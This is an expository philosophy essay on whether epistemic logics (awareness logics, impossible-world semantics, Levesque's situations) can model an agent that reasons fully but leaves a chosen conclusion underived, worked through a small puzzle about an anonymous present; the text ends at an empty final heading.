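# Can a logic describe an agent that reasons fully but leaves chosen conclusions underived?

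## Deductive closure and the agent it rules out

Epistemic logic deals with statements about what someone knows or believes. Georg Henrik von Wright began its modern study in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka wrote the first book on it, *Knowledge and Belief*, in 1962. Economists and computer scientists have since used it to reason about bargaining, card games and networks of machines. The standard systems assume that an agent who knows some statements also knows everything that follows from them. This property is called deductive closure, and no person has it. A student can know the rules of arithmetic and still not know whether a particular forty-digit number is prime.

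Attempts to relax the assumption of deductive closure have mostly tried to model ordinary human limits of time, memory and attention. An agent is harder to classify if it draws every conclusion that follows within one part of its knowledge, but leaves certain conclusions, chosen in advance, undrawn even though they follow from what it knows. To determine whether any logic can describe such an agent, we first need to understand why the standard logic cannot.

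### Knowledge as truth in every open world

In the standard account, an agent's information may leave open several ways things could be, which logicians call possible worlds. The agent knows a statement when it is true in every world left open, so learning amounts to ruling worlds out. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995), a standard textbook, illustrates this with poker. Alice must at first consider every deal that fits the cards in her own hand, and she comes to know that Bob holds the ace of spades once she has ruled out every deal in which he does not.

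A model of this kind has three parts: a set of worlds, a record of which basic statements are true at each world, and a relation R that links each world w to the worlds the agent cannot rule out when w is the actual one. The logical connectives behave at every world as they do in an elementary logic course, so φ∧ψ ("φ and ψ") is true at a world when φ and ψ both are, and ¬φ ("not φ") is true there when φ is not. Writing K for "the agent knows that", the clause for knowledge is:

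Kφ is true at w exactly when φ is true at every world v such that wRv.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates the clause. Zoe can hear her yard but cannot see it. The yard has a hen that clucks all the time. It has no dog, but if it did, the dog would never bark. Her hearing therefore leaves two worlds open, one with a hen and a dog and one with only a hen. "There is a hen" is true in both, so she knows it. "There is a dog" is true in only one, so she knows neither that there is a dog nor that there is none. Her information would be the same in either world, so "Zoe does not know that there is a dog" is true in both, and by the same clause she knows that too.

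### Why closure follows

The clause implies that Zoe knows everything that follows from what she knows, and every logical truth, though it doesn't mention reasoning. Suppose that at some world she knows φ and also knows φ→ψ ("if φ then ψ"). Take any open world v, meaning one she cannot rule out. Both φ and φ→ψ are true at v, and because v obeys ordinary logic, ψ is true there too. This holds for every open world, so she knows ψ. Now suppose that φ is a logical truth, such as "it is raining or it is not", or a formula a thousand pages long that is true whatever the facts. It is true at every world, including every open one, so Zoe knows it.

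Together, the two results give full closure. If φ and χ jointly entail ψ, then φ→(χ→ψ) is a logical truth, so the agent knows it. If the agent also knows φ and χ, applying the first result twice shows that it knows ψ. Longer lists of premises only need more applications. In *Resource-bounded inference with three-valued neighborhood semantics*, Klassen (2015) states that, in a simplified version of the standard approach, believing a set of sentences commits the agent to believing α exactly when the set entails α in classical logic. This commitment does not depend on what the agent can work out or how long it would take.

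Some properties of knowledge depend on R. Known statements are true because R links every world to itself, and Zoe's knowledge of her own ignorance relies on R being symmetric and transitive. A logician who finds either principle too strong can drop the matching condition on R. But Fagin and colleagues show that closure under known implication and knowledge of logical truths hold for any R. These two properties come from the worlds and the clause for K. A logic without them therefore has to change the worlds, change the clause, or interpret K as something other than what an agent has in mind.

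The result of full deductive closure is called logical omniscience. Hintikka recognised it in 1962, though he did not use that name, as Jago (2006) points out in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*. Hintikka wrote that a person who knows that p "may fail to see that p entails q", especially when p and q are complicated. The idealisation is a serious problem in some applications. For example, it implies that a codebreaker already knows the factors of every large number, since the factors follow from arithmetic. Robert Stalnaker, whom Klassen quotes, went further and argued that no computation makes sense as the activity of a deductively omniscient agent, because such an agent would have nothing left to compute.

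Hintikka kept his closure rules but reinterpreted them. If someone says "I know that p, but I do not know whether q", where q follows from p, he considers the statement *indefensible* rather than inconsistent. An argument that the speaker would accept leads from p to q, and once the speaker has seen it, it would be irrational to keep claiming not to know whether q. On this reading, the closure rules describe which conclusions a person could not reasonably resist.

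Roderick Chisholm objected that "indefensible" is the wrong word for a profession of ignorance, which may be true, and that if anything deserves blame it is the speaker's failure to draw the consequence. Jago argues that the definition also fails to match the logic. Almost everyone would accept, with little or no argument, that nothing is red all over and green all over at once, yet the logic does not make this sentence known to all. The logic also counts some conclusions as known even though no argument the agent would accept leads to them, because the sentence is too long for any physical agent to parse, or because the agent is an intuitionist, who rejects some rules of classical logic. Replacing "an argument the agent would accept" with "a proof" removes the mismatch, but then the definition says only that an agent counts as knowing q because q is provable from what the agent knows, which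 is the claim that needed justifying. Jago's objection seems decisive against using indefensibility to defend closure. It is still true, as originally observed, that a person can know the premises and lack the conclusion without contradicting anyone, themselves included.

### Implicit and explicit knowledge

In the same book, Hintikka had mentioned another way out without favouring it, which was that K could stand for what follows from the agent's knowledge. Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, built on this reading. He wanted a notion of belief suited to knowledge representation, the part of AI research concerned with programs that store statements and answer questions from them. On his account, the standard operator describes what the world would be like if the agent's beliefs were true. If I believe that the train leaves at noon and that my watch is ten minutes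 slow, then in a world where both beliefs are true the train leaves when my watch reads ten to twelve, whether or not I have ever put the two together. Closure then describes that world and doesn't require me to have drawn every inference from my beliefs.

This replaces the standard theory's single notion of knowledge with two. Implicit knowledge (I) is everything that follows from what the agent knows, whether or not the agent has noticed it. Explicit knowledge (E) is what the agent actually holds and can use. Levesque wrote about belief, but the distinction applies unchanged to knowledge. I is closed under deduction by definition, and it contains everything in E because a statement follows from itself. The distinction leaves open how E behaves. Levesque's proposal for E relied on partial states of affairs, which settle some statements and leave others undecided.

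The muddy children puzzle, which Fagin and colleagues analyse, shows why the difference matters once an agent has to act. Some children have mud on their foreheads, and each child sees the others' foreheads but not its own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them knows the state of its own forehead. If exactly two are muddy, each of them sees one muddy face, so both answer "No" the first time. Each can then reason that if it were clean, the other would have seen no mud and said "Yes" at once. Both therefore conclude that they are muddy and say "Yes" the second time. A child who reasons slowly has the same information, and under the standard semantics the child knows the answer, but it will still say "No" because the knowledge is in I and not in E.

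The agent who holds back chosen conclusions is a question about E. Nobody needs to deny that the conclusions are in I.

### The present

One simple example will test every system. A present arrives without a card, and the recipient knows four things about it. These four things form the base, the finite list of statements an agent starts from.

1. Ann or Ben sent it (a∨b).
2. If Ben sent it, he posted it in Hull (b→h).
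3. Nobody posted it in Hull (¬h).
4. If Ann sent it, the shop has sold its last vase (a→s).

The recipient enjoys not knowing who the giver is, and would like to have every conclusion that these statements support except a, that Ann sent it. But a is easy to derive. Statements 2 and 3 give ¬b, because if Ben had sent the present, he would have posted it in Hull, and nobody did. Statement 1 and ¬b give a. Statement 4 and a give s, that the shop is out of vases. Each step applies one elementary rule. However, s can also be derived without concluding a. Statements 1 and 4 give "Ben sent it or the shop has sold its last vase" (b∨s), and ¬b then leaves s. So wanting s without a is not absurd on its face.

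The standard semantics cannot describe the recipient. Four basic statements, each true or false, make sixteen possible worlds. Knowing ¬h rules out eight of them. Knowing b→h rules out four more, since b must be false if h is. Then a∨b removes the two remaining worlds in which Ann did not send the present, and a→s removes the one in which she did but the shop still has a vase. In the only world left, Ann sent the present, Ben did not, nobody posted it in Hull, and the last vase is gone. For the recipient not to know a, the clause for K requires an open world where a is false, but no such world makes all four known statements true.

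The recipient's wish comes to three demands on E:

- E contains all four statements of the base.
- E does not contain a, the withheld conclusion.
- E contains every other consequence of the base that lies in a named region.

The region needs to be specified because "every conclusion except a" literally includes ¬¬a and a∧s, and either one reveals the secret. A natural choice is the set of statements built from b, h and s alone, none of which are about Ann. Reasoning without limit here means that the recipient must hold ¬b, s, ¬b∧s, h→s and so on without end in that region. The region could also be narrower, leaving out ¬b because it yields a in one step when combined with statement 1, or wider, including some statements about Ann. A logic may meet the demands for one region and fail them for another.

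Only some forms of closure rule out the recipient. Jago lists seven conditions under the heading of logical omniscience, and the recipient can satisfy some of them and still leave a underived. Two examples are that whoever knows φ∧ψ also knows φ and knows ψ, and that whoever knows φ also knows φ∨ψ. No single statement in the base entails a, but the first three jointly do. The recipient therefore has to break closure where separate pieces of knowledge combine, while still combining other pieces freely, since deriving ¬b or s also takes more than one premise.

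### Underived and underivable

An agent can fail to hold a in two ways. The recipient described so far holds all four statements but lacks a, which follows from them, so for this recipient a is *underived*. Suppose a neighbour has heard about the present but never learned that the sender was Ann or Ben. The neighbour knows that Ben did not send it, that nobody posted it in Hull and, from a shop assistant, that the last vase is gone. Two worlds remain open, which differ only in whether Ann sent the present. The neighbour also lacks a, but here a is *underivable*, because it does not follow from anything the neighbour holds.

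Standard possible-worlds semantics easily describes the neighbour. The neighbour holds every consequence about Ben, Hull and the vase that the recipient is supposed to hold, and does not hold a. The neighbour fails only the requirement that the base stay whole, because a∨b is missing from it. The two would give the same answer if asked who sent the present, but only the recipient could derive a with more time and no new information.

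In a formal system, an agent that has the premises but leaves a conclusion underived is easy to confuse with one that lacks a premise, because both cases appear as a formula missing from a set. A logic that seems to describe the first agent may have removed a premise and so described the second. Some philosophers hold that premises already contain their conclusions, and on that view a logic can describe only the second.

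The same question has come up in AI design. In a short wiki entry, *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) considered an AI that would not model some chosen part of reality, and wrote that nobody had investigated how to build one that would also want to stay that way. One of his examples is a very good mathematician who never knows whether 333 is prime. Such a mathematician can hardly lack the premises, so the answer would have to stay underived. Yudkowsky wondered whether the mathematician must also avoid adding up the digits of 333, and what would happen when someone asked for 3 times (100 + 10 + 1). His other example is an AI that predicts everything well except the contents of your basement. He suspected that naive designs for this AI would end up building something that was not technically a model of the basement but did the same job. He allowed that practical uses might need only a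 good enough exclusion.

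## Knowledge filtered by awareness

If explicit knowledge is only a part of implicit knowledge, a logic needs a rule for picking out that part. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985) offers one. Roughly, an agent has to be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness* (Kubono and Tojo, 2025) gives the example of a woman reading a cookbook. She knows the colour of her phone but isn't thinking about it, and if someone asks, she will have the answer at once. The question changes what she is attending to, while her information stays the same.

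### The awareness function

The logic adds an awareness function to the standard model. For each world w, this function gives a set of formulas A(w), called the awareness set, which represents what the agent can entertain there. The operator I takes over the standard clause for K, and two new clauses define the other operators:

- Aφ is true at w exactly when φ belongs to A(w).
- Eφ is true at w exactly when Iφ and Aφ are both true at w.

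Implicit knowledge is therefore still closed under logical consequence, but explicit knowledge need not be. An agent that explicitly knows φ and φ→ψ also implicitly knows ψ, but it does not explicitly know ψ if ψ is missing from its awareness set. For the same reason, an agent can fail to know a logical truth explicitly.

With this repair, every world still obeys ordinary logic, and learning still means ruling worlds out. A logician can also adjust the repair to fit a particular agent by placing conditions on its awareness sets. Giordani's *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief* lists ten such conditions that others have proposed, each with a matching axiom. For instance, if awareness of φ∧ψ always brings awareness of φ and of ψ, then whoever explicitly knows the conjunction explicitly knows each half. Dropping that condition allows for an agent that misses even this step.

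The journal version, *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* (1988), stressed that the problem of logical omniscience has several sources, and an awareness set can represent more than one of them. An agent may lack a concept or lack time. Fagin and Halpern suggested reading "aware of φ" as "able to compute whether φ is true within a certain time or space". On that reading, the awareness set could be the formulas a program can settle in one second.

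Awareness sets contain sentences, whereas R relates only worlds. Schipper (2014), in the handbook chapter *Awareness*, describes a theorem that Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proved in 1998. If knowledge and unawareness depend only on the set of worlds where a statement is true, then under a few modest assumptions no model can contain a genuine case of unawareness. The theorem does not apply to awareness sets because they can include one of two statements that are true at exactly the same worlds and leave out the other. Konolige (1986), in *What Awareness Isn't*, was an early critic of this dependence on wording.

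### Leaving out a single formula

The basic version of the logic uses general awareness, in which an awareness set can be any set of formulas. Schipper suggests using it to model people who search online and stop at the first satisfactory result, so that what they are aware of depends on the order of the results. If φ∧ψ represents a list with φ at the top, such a person's awareness set could contain φ∧ψ but not ψ∧φ.

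General awareness makes it easy to withhold a from the recipient of the present. If the awareness set contains every formula except a, the recipient explicitly knows all four statements of the base, as well as ¬b and s, but not a. But the recipient still explicitly knows the secret in other wordings, such as ¬¬a ("it is not the case that Ann did not send it"), a∧s ("Ann sent it and the shop has sold its last vase") and a∨a, because all three are implicit knowledge and in the awareness set.

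A better choice of set avoids this by containing only the four statements of the base and every formula built from b, h and s. Neither ¬¬a nor a∧s is in this set, and none of the formulas in it that the recipient implicitly knows entails a by itself. E contains the whole base, omits a, and contains every consequence of the base that uses only b, h and s, so this recipient meets all three demands set out earlier. Logicians in the 1980s could therefore describe a recipient that meets the specification as literally stated.

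The description explains nothing, because whoever drew up the awareness set already knew what to leave out, and would have to revise it by hand if the recipient learned another fact about Ann. Such a set also probably doesn't represent awareness in the sense of what someone can entertain, since it makes the recipient aware of "Ann or Ben sent it" but unaware of "Ann sent it".

If whoever is aware of a formula must also be aware of its parts, then, as Giordani points out, explicit knowledge is closed under implication. An agent that explicitly knows φ and φ→ψ implicitly knows ψ, and it is aware of ψ because ψ is part of φ→ψ, so it explicitly knows ψ. In the recipient's case, statement 1 is in E, so a∨b is in the awareness set, and so is a. The recipient implicitly knows a, so it explicitly knows a too. An awareness set closed under taking parts therefore cannot contain statement 1 and leave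 out a.

General awareness can therefore describe the recipient only if "aware" means something other than "able to entertain". Reading it as "able to compute in time" does not help much, because a is only two or three elementary steps from the base, while some consequences in the region of b, h and s take thousands. A limit on effort that excluded a would presumably also exclude most of the region.

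### Awareness fixed by vocabulary

Economists have mostly used a stricter version, in which an agent is aware of a formula exactly when it is aware of every atomic statement in it. This is known in the literature as awareness generated by primitive propositions, and is called atom-generated awareness here. Schipper illustrates it with the owner of a firm worth $100 a share and a possible buyer. The owner is aware of a lawsuit that may lower the share price by $20 but has never thought of an innovation that may raise it by $20, so the owner's awareness set contains formulas about the lawsuit and none about the innovation. The reverse is true of the buyer. Each reasons without error about whatever they can conceive, and the owner explicitly knows that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit.

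Let Q be the set of atoms the agent is aware of, and let L(Q) be the set of all formulas built from them. The awareness set is then L(Q), and the clause for E becomes:

Eφ is true exactly when Iφ is true and φ belongs to L(Q).

Explicit knowledge is therefore all the implicit knowledge that the agent's vocabulary can express, so E is closed under entailment within that vocabulary. Suppose the agent explicitly knows φ₁, …, φₙ, and these jointly entail some ψ in L(Q). The agent implicitly knows each φ, and implicit knowledge is closed under entailment, so it implicitly knows ψ. Since ψ is in L(Q), the agent is also aware of ψ and so explicitly knows it. The argument works for any number of premises and derivations of any length, even if ψ contains atoms from Q that no premise mentions.

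Schipper reports an axiom system by Halpern and Rêgo that describes this kind of agent without mentioning implicit knowledge. One of its axioms is closure under known implication, which makes the standard agent omniscient. Modica and Rustichini (1999) likewise distinguish unawareness from weak deduction. Their agent keeps the standard agent's full deductive power, but only within its domain of awareness.

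This comes close to the recipient's wish. Let Q contain b, h and s, but not a. Only one combination of truth values for these three atoms is compatible with the base, so the recipient explicitly knows either each statement in this vocabulary or its negation. E contains ¬b, s, ¬b∧s, h→s and infinitely many other statements. Rewording is also no longer a problem, since ¬¬a and a∧s both contain a and are therefore excluded from E.

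Statements 1 and 4 in the base mention Ann, so the recipient no longer explicitly knows either of them. The recipient now explicitly knows exactly what follows, in the atoms b, h and s, from "Ben did not send it", "nobody posted it in Hull" and "the shop has sold its last vase". The neighbour in the earlier comparison knew the same things. Nothing in E entails a, so a cannot be derived from the recipient's explicit knowledge, although it still follows from the implicit knowledge behind it. Rewriting the base to eliminate the atom a, so that it no longer mentions Ann, would give the same result.

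Atom-generated awareness also can't withhold a conclusion made of words the agent needs. If the recipient wanted to be spared ¬b rather than a, awareness would have to exclude the atom b, which would also exclude "if Ben sent it, he posted it in Hull". An agent aware of b and s must also be aware of b∨s. For the same reason, atom-generated awareness can't describe Yudkowsky's mathematician, who never learns whether 333 is prime. The question uses only the vocabulary of arithmetic, and without that vocabulary the mathematician would lose the rest of the subject.

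Schipper also questions what it means to call a "implicitly known" here. He compares it to Isaac Newton saying "I know the theory of relativity but unfortunately I am not aware of it". Some authors explain implicit knowledge as what the agent would know if it became aware. Schipper replies that becoming aware might change the agent's state of mind so much that the old implicit knowledge would not carry over. This seems less troubling for the recipient than for Newton, because the recipient was given statement 1. But the model does not record that. It contains only a set of worlds in which a is true.

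### Conclusions without their steps

The recipient explicitly knows s, which is suspicious because every derivation of s from the base uses statement 4, and statement 4 mentions Ann. The only statements of the base available within the vocabulary b, h and s are 2 and 3, which imply ¬b but nothing about the vase.

Kubono and Tojo trace this to a formula that is valid in Fagin and Halpern's logic:

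I(φ) ∧ I(φ→ψ) → (Aψ → Eψ).

If the agent implicitly knows φ and φ→ψ, then it implicitly knows ψ, and by the definition of E it only needs to be aware of ψ to know ψ explicitly. It doesn't need to be aware of φ, so it can explicitly know a conclusion even if it cannot entertain the steps that lead to it.

Their example is a geometry exam in which two students have to say whether an angle x is 30 degrees. The solution uses three facts. The sides of a triangle with angles of 30, 60 and 90 degrees are in the ratio 1 : √3 : 2. An exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two interior angles that are not next to it. Angles opposite equal sides are equal. The first fact implies that two sides in the diagram are equal. By the second, two angles sum to 60 degrees, and because the sides opposite them are equal, each is 30 degrees.

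Both students have learned all three facts and can see the diagram, so both implicitly know the answer. One has all three facts in mind. The other has forgotten about exterior angles, and so never arrives at the sum of 60 degrees. But both are aware of the statement "angle x is 30 degrees", because it is printed in the question. By Fagin and Halpern's definition, the forgetful student therefore explicitly knows the answer, which is plainly wrong if explicit knowledge is supposed to be what a person can use.

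The objection depends on how one reads E. General awareness could avoid it by leaving the answer out of the forgetful student's awareness set, on the ground that the student cannot work it out in time. Atom-generated awareness cannot do this, because the student has the words. A defender could still reply that E only records which parts of an agent's information concern the matters on its mind, however the agent came by them. People do keep conclusions after forgetting the grounds for them, so the recipient could have worked out s last week and since stopped thinking about Ann.

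But the recipient is meant to draw conclusions as well as keep them. If deriving s requires statement 4, some part of the recipient has been handling statements about Ann, and the awareness set describes only the part that gives the answers. I think the objection succeeds against the original logic as an account of a reasoner confined to its vocabulary.

### Worlds the agent cannot tell apart

Kubono and Tojo propose a repair that starts from a second way in which worlds can look alike. Two worlds are awareness-equivalent for an agent if it is aware of the same atoms in both and those atoms have the same truth values in both. If the worlds differ only in matters the agent cannot think about, it cannot tell them apart.

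The agent explicitly knows φ, written Eφ, when it is aware of φ and φ is true at every world reachable from the actual world by one or more rounds of two steps. The first step goes to any awareness-equivalent world, and the second goes from there to any world that implicit knowledge leaves open. Explicit knowledge still implies awareness by definition. It also still implies implicit knowledge, because the worlds reached include all those that implicit knowledge leaves open at the actual world. But the agent can now be aware of φ and implicitly know it without explicitly knowing it.

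The exam example needs only three worlds. In the actual world, the two angles sum to 60 degrees and x is 30 degrees. In the second, the sum is not 60 but x is still 30. In the third, the sum is not 60 and x is not 30. The last inference fails without the sum, so in the second world neither student could rule out the third. The forgetful student is unaware of the sum and so cannot tell the actual world from the second. This student's path therefore leads through the second world to the third, where the answer is false, so the student does not explicitly know it. The other student can tell the first two worlds apart, so this student's path reaches only the actual world, and the student explicitly knows the answer.

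The same construction works for the present. The recipient is aware of b, h and s in all three of the following worlds.

| World | a | b | h | s | Worlds that implicit knowledge leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ (actual) | true | false | false | true | w₁ |
| w₂ | false | false | false | true | w₂, w₃ |
| w₃ | false | false | false | false | w₂, w₃ |

At w₁ the recipient implicitly knows the whole base, including a and s. In Fagin and Halpern's logic, Es is true at w₁, because the recipient implicitly knows s and s is in the vocabulary. Under the repair, w₁ and w₂ agree on b, h and s, so the recipient can move from w₁ to w₂ and then to w₃, where s is false. Es is therefore false at w₁. The recipient still explicitly knows ¬h, b→h and ¬b, which are true in all three worlds.

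So the repaired recipient knows what statements 2 and 3 support by themselves, and no longer has a conclusion without visible grounds. But s was one of the conclusions the recipient wanted. The third demand now fails for the region of b, h and s. Atom-generated awareness had already failed the first demand. If the recipient became aware of a, both a and s would become explicit at once, because in this logic E and I coincide for an agent that is aware of every atom.

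The repair doesn't force this result, however. In a model that contains only w₁, the recipient has the same implicit knowledge and the same awareness there, but there is no other world to consider, so Es is true. Es is also true if the model contains only w₁ and w₂ and w₂ leaves open only itself, and these two worlds are the neighbour's. The recipient can also lose too much explicit knowledge. If w₂ left open a world where someone did post the present in Hull, the recipient would no longer explicitly know ¬h, which is statement 3 of the base and doesn't mention Ann. What the recipient explicitly knows thus depends on what the recipient would implicitly know in worlds that are not actual. The base and the awareness set don't settle that, so the modeller has to decide it when linking the worlds.

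This sensitivity also makes the new language more expressive than the old one. Kubono and Tojo give two models, one with three worlds and one with a single world, that agree on every formula of Fagin and Halpern's language but differ on whether the agent explicitly knows a certain atom. No formula of the old language can therefore express the new E. Replacing the old Eφ with Iφ∧Aφ translates each old formula into the new language, and a formula is valid in the old logic exactly when its translation is valid in the new one. Kubono and Tojo also give a complete set of axioms.

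The agents still explicitly know every statement that follows from their explicit knowledge and uses only permitted atoms. This account excludes agents that have every concept they need but have not finished thinking, such as a chess player who knows the rules perfectly but overlooks a checkmate.

### Awareness computed from what the agent stores

Giordani thinks this unfinished thinking is the main problem with defining explicit belief as implicit belief plus awareness. A mathematician who accepts the axioms of arithmetic may be trying to find out whether some statement follows from them. If it does follow and the mathematician understands it, then on this definition the mathematician already explicitly believes it. So nobody could be unsure of a theorem while looking for its proof. The definition also rules out some mistakes. In the version of the logic that doesn't allow inconsistent implicit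 beliefs, Gottlob Frege could never have explicitly believed his Basic Law V, which turned out to be contradictory.

Giordani's second objection is that the definition breaks the link between implicit and explicit belief. Implicit belief was supposed to be whatever follows from explicit belief, but in an awareness model R alone determines implicit belief. For any atom outside the awareness set, there is a model in which the agent implicitly believes that atom, whatever its explicit beliefs are. For example, the recipient with the vocabulary b, h and s has a in I but nothing in E to support it. Giordani instead takes explicit belief as basic, as a database of sentences, and defines implicit belief as what follows from the database.

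Lorini and Song, in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, build a logic of several agents on the same idea and extend it to awareness. Each agent has a belief base, which is a set of formulas, and everything else is computed from it:

- The agent explicitly believes α exactly when α is in its base.
- The agent is aware of an atom exactly when the atom occurs in some formula of its base, and aware of a formula exactly when it is aware of all the atoms in it.
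- The agent implicitly believes φ exactly when φ is true in every state, among those compatible with what the agents take for granted together, in which all the formulas of its base are true.

Explicit belief implies both implicit belief and awareness, as before, but the two together no longer imply explicit belief. Lorini and Song give the example of an agent whose base contains p₁, p₂, (p₂∧p₃)→p₄ and p₁→p₃. The atom p₄ is in the agent's vocabulary and follows from the base in two steps of inference. The agent implicitly believes p₄ and is aware of it, but does not explicitly believe it because it has not deduced it yet.

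For now, let the base be the original four statements. The recipient explicitly believes all four and is aware of a, since a occurs in the first and the fourth. The recipient believes a implicitly but not explicitly. Here a is underived in the full sense, because the recipient has all the premises and understands the question. When awareness is computed this way, an agent that stores "Ann or Ben sent it" must be aware of "Ann sent it", so unawareness can never be the reason why the recipient lacks a.

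However, the recipient also lacks every other conclusion. Neither ¬b nor s is in the base, and explicit belief in this logic is not closed under any rule of inference, so an agent can believe p without believing p∧p. The definition allows infinite bases, so one could add every consequence that uses only b, h and s. The recipient would then meet all three demands, as with the hand-picked awareness set, but only by storing an infinite list, without reasoning at all.

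The logic does give a clear account of learning. When an agent privately adds a statement to its base, we recompute its awareness and implicit beliefs. Suppose the neighbour's base contains ¬b, ¬h and s, and someone tells the neighbour that the sender was Ann or Ben. The base gains a∨b, the atom a enters the neighbour's vocabulary, and a immediately becomes an implicit belief. It does not become an explicit belief, although it follows in one elementary step from a∨b and ¬b, which are both in the base.

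Lorini and Song place their logic between the two older forms of awareness. They translate the logic of atom-generated awareness into theirs by rendering its explicit belief as implicit belief plus awareness, and translate theirs into the logic of general awareness by adding special atoms that record which atoms each agent is aware of. Both translations lengthen formulas at most polynomially. Lorini and Song use them to show that checking whether a description of such agents is consistent, meaning that some model makes it true, is PSPACE-complete. A computer can therefore solve the problem with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the description, though perhaps not in a reasonable time, and the problem is as hard as any other of that kind. Standard multi-agent logics without awareness are already PSPACE-hard.

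## Worlds in which logic fails

Awareness logics keep every world logically sound and filter what the agent would otherwise know. Another family of systems instead adds worlds that break the laws of logic. An agent still knows whatever is true at every world it has not ruled out, as in the standard account, but those worlds now include some where logic fails.

### Options that only look possible

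In 1975 Hintikka returned to the problem he had noticed in 1962. As Jago recounts, he kept the standard clause for knowledge and blamed the usually unstated assumption that every world an agent's information leaves open is logically possible. Hintikka took it as plain that people miss consequences of what they know, and he gave up the assumption. He thought such people have to reckon with options that "only look possible but which contain hidden contradictions". Jago rejects the defence of closure on which deduction never teaches anyone anything, because the premises of a valid argument already contain its conclusion. He replies that mathematicians plainly learned something new from the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

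Allowing worlds in which logic fails treats ignorance of a consequence like any other ignorance. Zoe does not know that there is a dog in her yard because she has not ruled out a world without one. Similarly, a student who knows the rules of arithmetic but not that some large number is prime has not ruled out a world in which the rules hold and the number is composite. No such world could exist, but the student can't see that yet. Working out the answer rules out that world, just as an observation could.

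Hintikka wanted these worlds to be only subtly faulty, and he took them from the logician Veikko Rantala. Checking a statement about "everyone" or "someone" in one of Rantala's models is like drawing people from an urn whose contents may change between draws. Each nested "every" or "some" takes one draw. Suppose there are two people: Carl, who knows himself and Dora, and Dora, who knows only herself. "Everyone knows someone who knows everyone" is false of them, because Dora knows only herself and she doesn't know Carl. But checking the statement takes three draws, and if Carl is removed from the urn before the third, the statement comes out true. Statements that need only one or two draws keep their normal truth values, so an agent who can follow only those can't tell this world from an ordinary one.

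Urn worlds don't help with the recipient of the present because, as Jago points out, they obey all the ordinary laws for "and", "or" and "not", and a follows from the base by those laws alone. Jago also doubts that the number of draws measures anyone's ability. A mathematician who proves a theorem of a certain depth can evidently handle that depth, so the account implies that she knows every consequence at that depth of what she knows, including theorems unrelated to the one she proved.

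### Truth by list

In 1982 Rantala dropped the requirement that the extra worlds be nearly normal. At his new worlds any statement can be true or false, whatever the truth values of its parts. Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, give a compact version for one agent. A model contains possible worlds, impossible worlds, and a selection of worlds of either kind that the agent considers. Each impossible world w comes with a set of formulas C(w). With E for the agent's knowledge, the clauses are:

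- At a possible world, "and", "not" and the basic statements behave as usual.
- At an impossible world w, φ is true exactly when φ belongs to C(w).
- Eφ is true at a possible world exactly when φ is true at every world the agent considers, possible or impossible.

C(w) can be any set of formulas. It may contain p∧q without p, or both p and ¬p. Implicit knowledge I uses the same clause as E but is evaluated only over possible worlds. A formula is valid when it is true at every possible world of every model, so adding impossible worlds does not change which formulas of ordinary logic are valid. For example, p∨¬p is still valid, but E(p∨¬p) is not, because the agent may be considering an impossible world w where C(w) omits p∨¬p.

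It is hard to say what an impossible world is. Max Cresswell suggested in 1973 that it is a world where logical words such as "and" and "not" have different meanings. Jago objects that first-year students easily spot when someone is using "and" in a non-standard way. They could therefore rule out all such worlds, and by Cresswell's account they would know every propositional logical truth, which they don't. A more modest answer is that an impossible world is an inconsistent set of sentences. Wansing's *A General Possible Worlds Framework for Reasoning about Knowledge and Belief* defines such worlds as points where the truth of a statement need not depend on the truth of its parts, and suggests thinking of them as databases that may be inconsistent. This definition is enough for the clauses above.

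Wansing also shows that this framework covers awareness. For each state of an awareness model, he adds one impossible world whose list is the agent's awareness set at that state. The agent then knows φ when φ is true at every open possible world and is on the list, which is Fagin and Halpern's definition of explicit knowledge. The hand-picked awareness set that met all three of the recipient's demands can therefore also serve as the list of an impossible world.

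### Situations with gaps and clashes

Levesque's logic of explicit belief used situations, which are worlds with more structure than a list. A situation can support the truth of a basic statement, its falsity, neither or both. The logical connectives mostly behave as usual. A situation supports ¬φ when it supports the falsity of φ, φ∧ψ when it supports both parts, and φ∨ψ when it supports at least one. The conditional φ→ψ is short for ¬φ∨ψ. An agent explicitly believes φ when every situation it considers supports φ.

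Levesque showed that closure fails by listing four sets of beliefs that an agent can have:

- It believes p and p→q but not q. One of its situations supports both the truth and the falsity of p and leaves q open. The falsity of p is enough to support p→q.
- It does not believe p∨¬p, because one of its situations leaves p open.
- It believes p but not p∧(q∨¬q), although the two are logically equivalent. Here a situation supports p and leaves q open.
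- It believes both p and ¬p but not q, so a contradiction does not commit it to believing everything.

He also proved that believing α guarantees believing β if and only if α entails β in relevance logic. Relevance logics require premises to be relevant to the conclusion, so in them a contradiction does not entail every statement.

Written with "or" in place of "if", the recipient's base consists of a∨b, ¬b∨h, ¬h and ¬a∨s. A literal is a basic statement or its negation. In Levesque's logic, an "or"-statement made of literals follows from this base only if it contains every literal of one of the four statements. If it doesn't, as with a by itself, some situation supports every literal except those in it. That situation supports the whole base, because each of the four statements has a literal that the "or"-statement lacks, but it doesn't support the "or"-statement.

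By this test the recipient need not believe a, as desired, but need not believe ¬b or s either. The same rule leads from a∨b and ¬b to a and from ¬b∨h and ¬h to ¬b. This rule fails throughout Levesque's logic, whether the subject is Ann, Hull or the vase. The logic models someone who reasons cautiously about everything, perhaps because their information may be contradictory, but it cannot model someone who is cautious about only one conclusion.

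Jago also shows that in logics of this kind, an agent who knows φ and φ→ψ must know ψ∨(φ∧¬φ), that is, "ψ, or else a contradiction". By the same reasoning, the recipient of the present has to believe "Ann sent it, or Ben both did and did not send it, or somebody both did and did not post it in Hull". Most people would rule out the contradictions and conclude that Ann sent it. A defender could reply that the recipient believes the long statement only implicitly. But, as Jago notes, anyone who accepts that reply could have used it to defend ordinary closure without the extra worlds.

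### Any list will do

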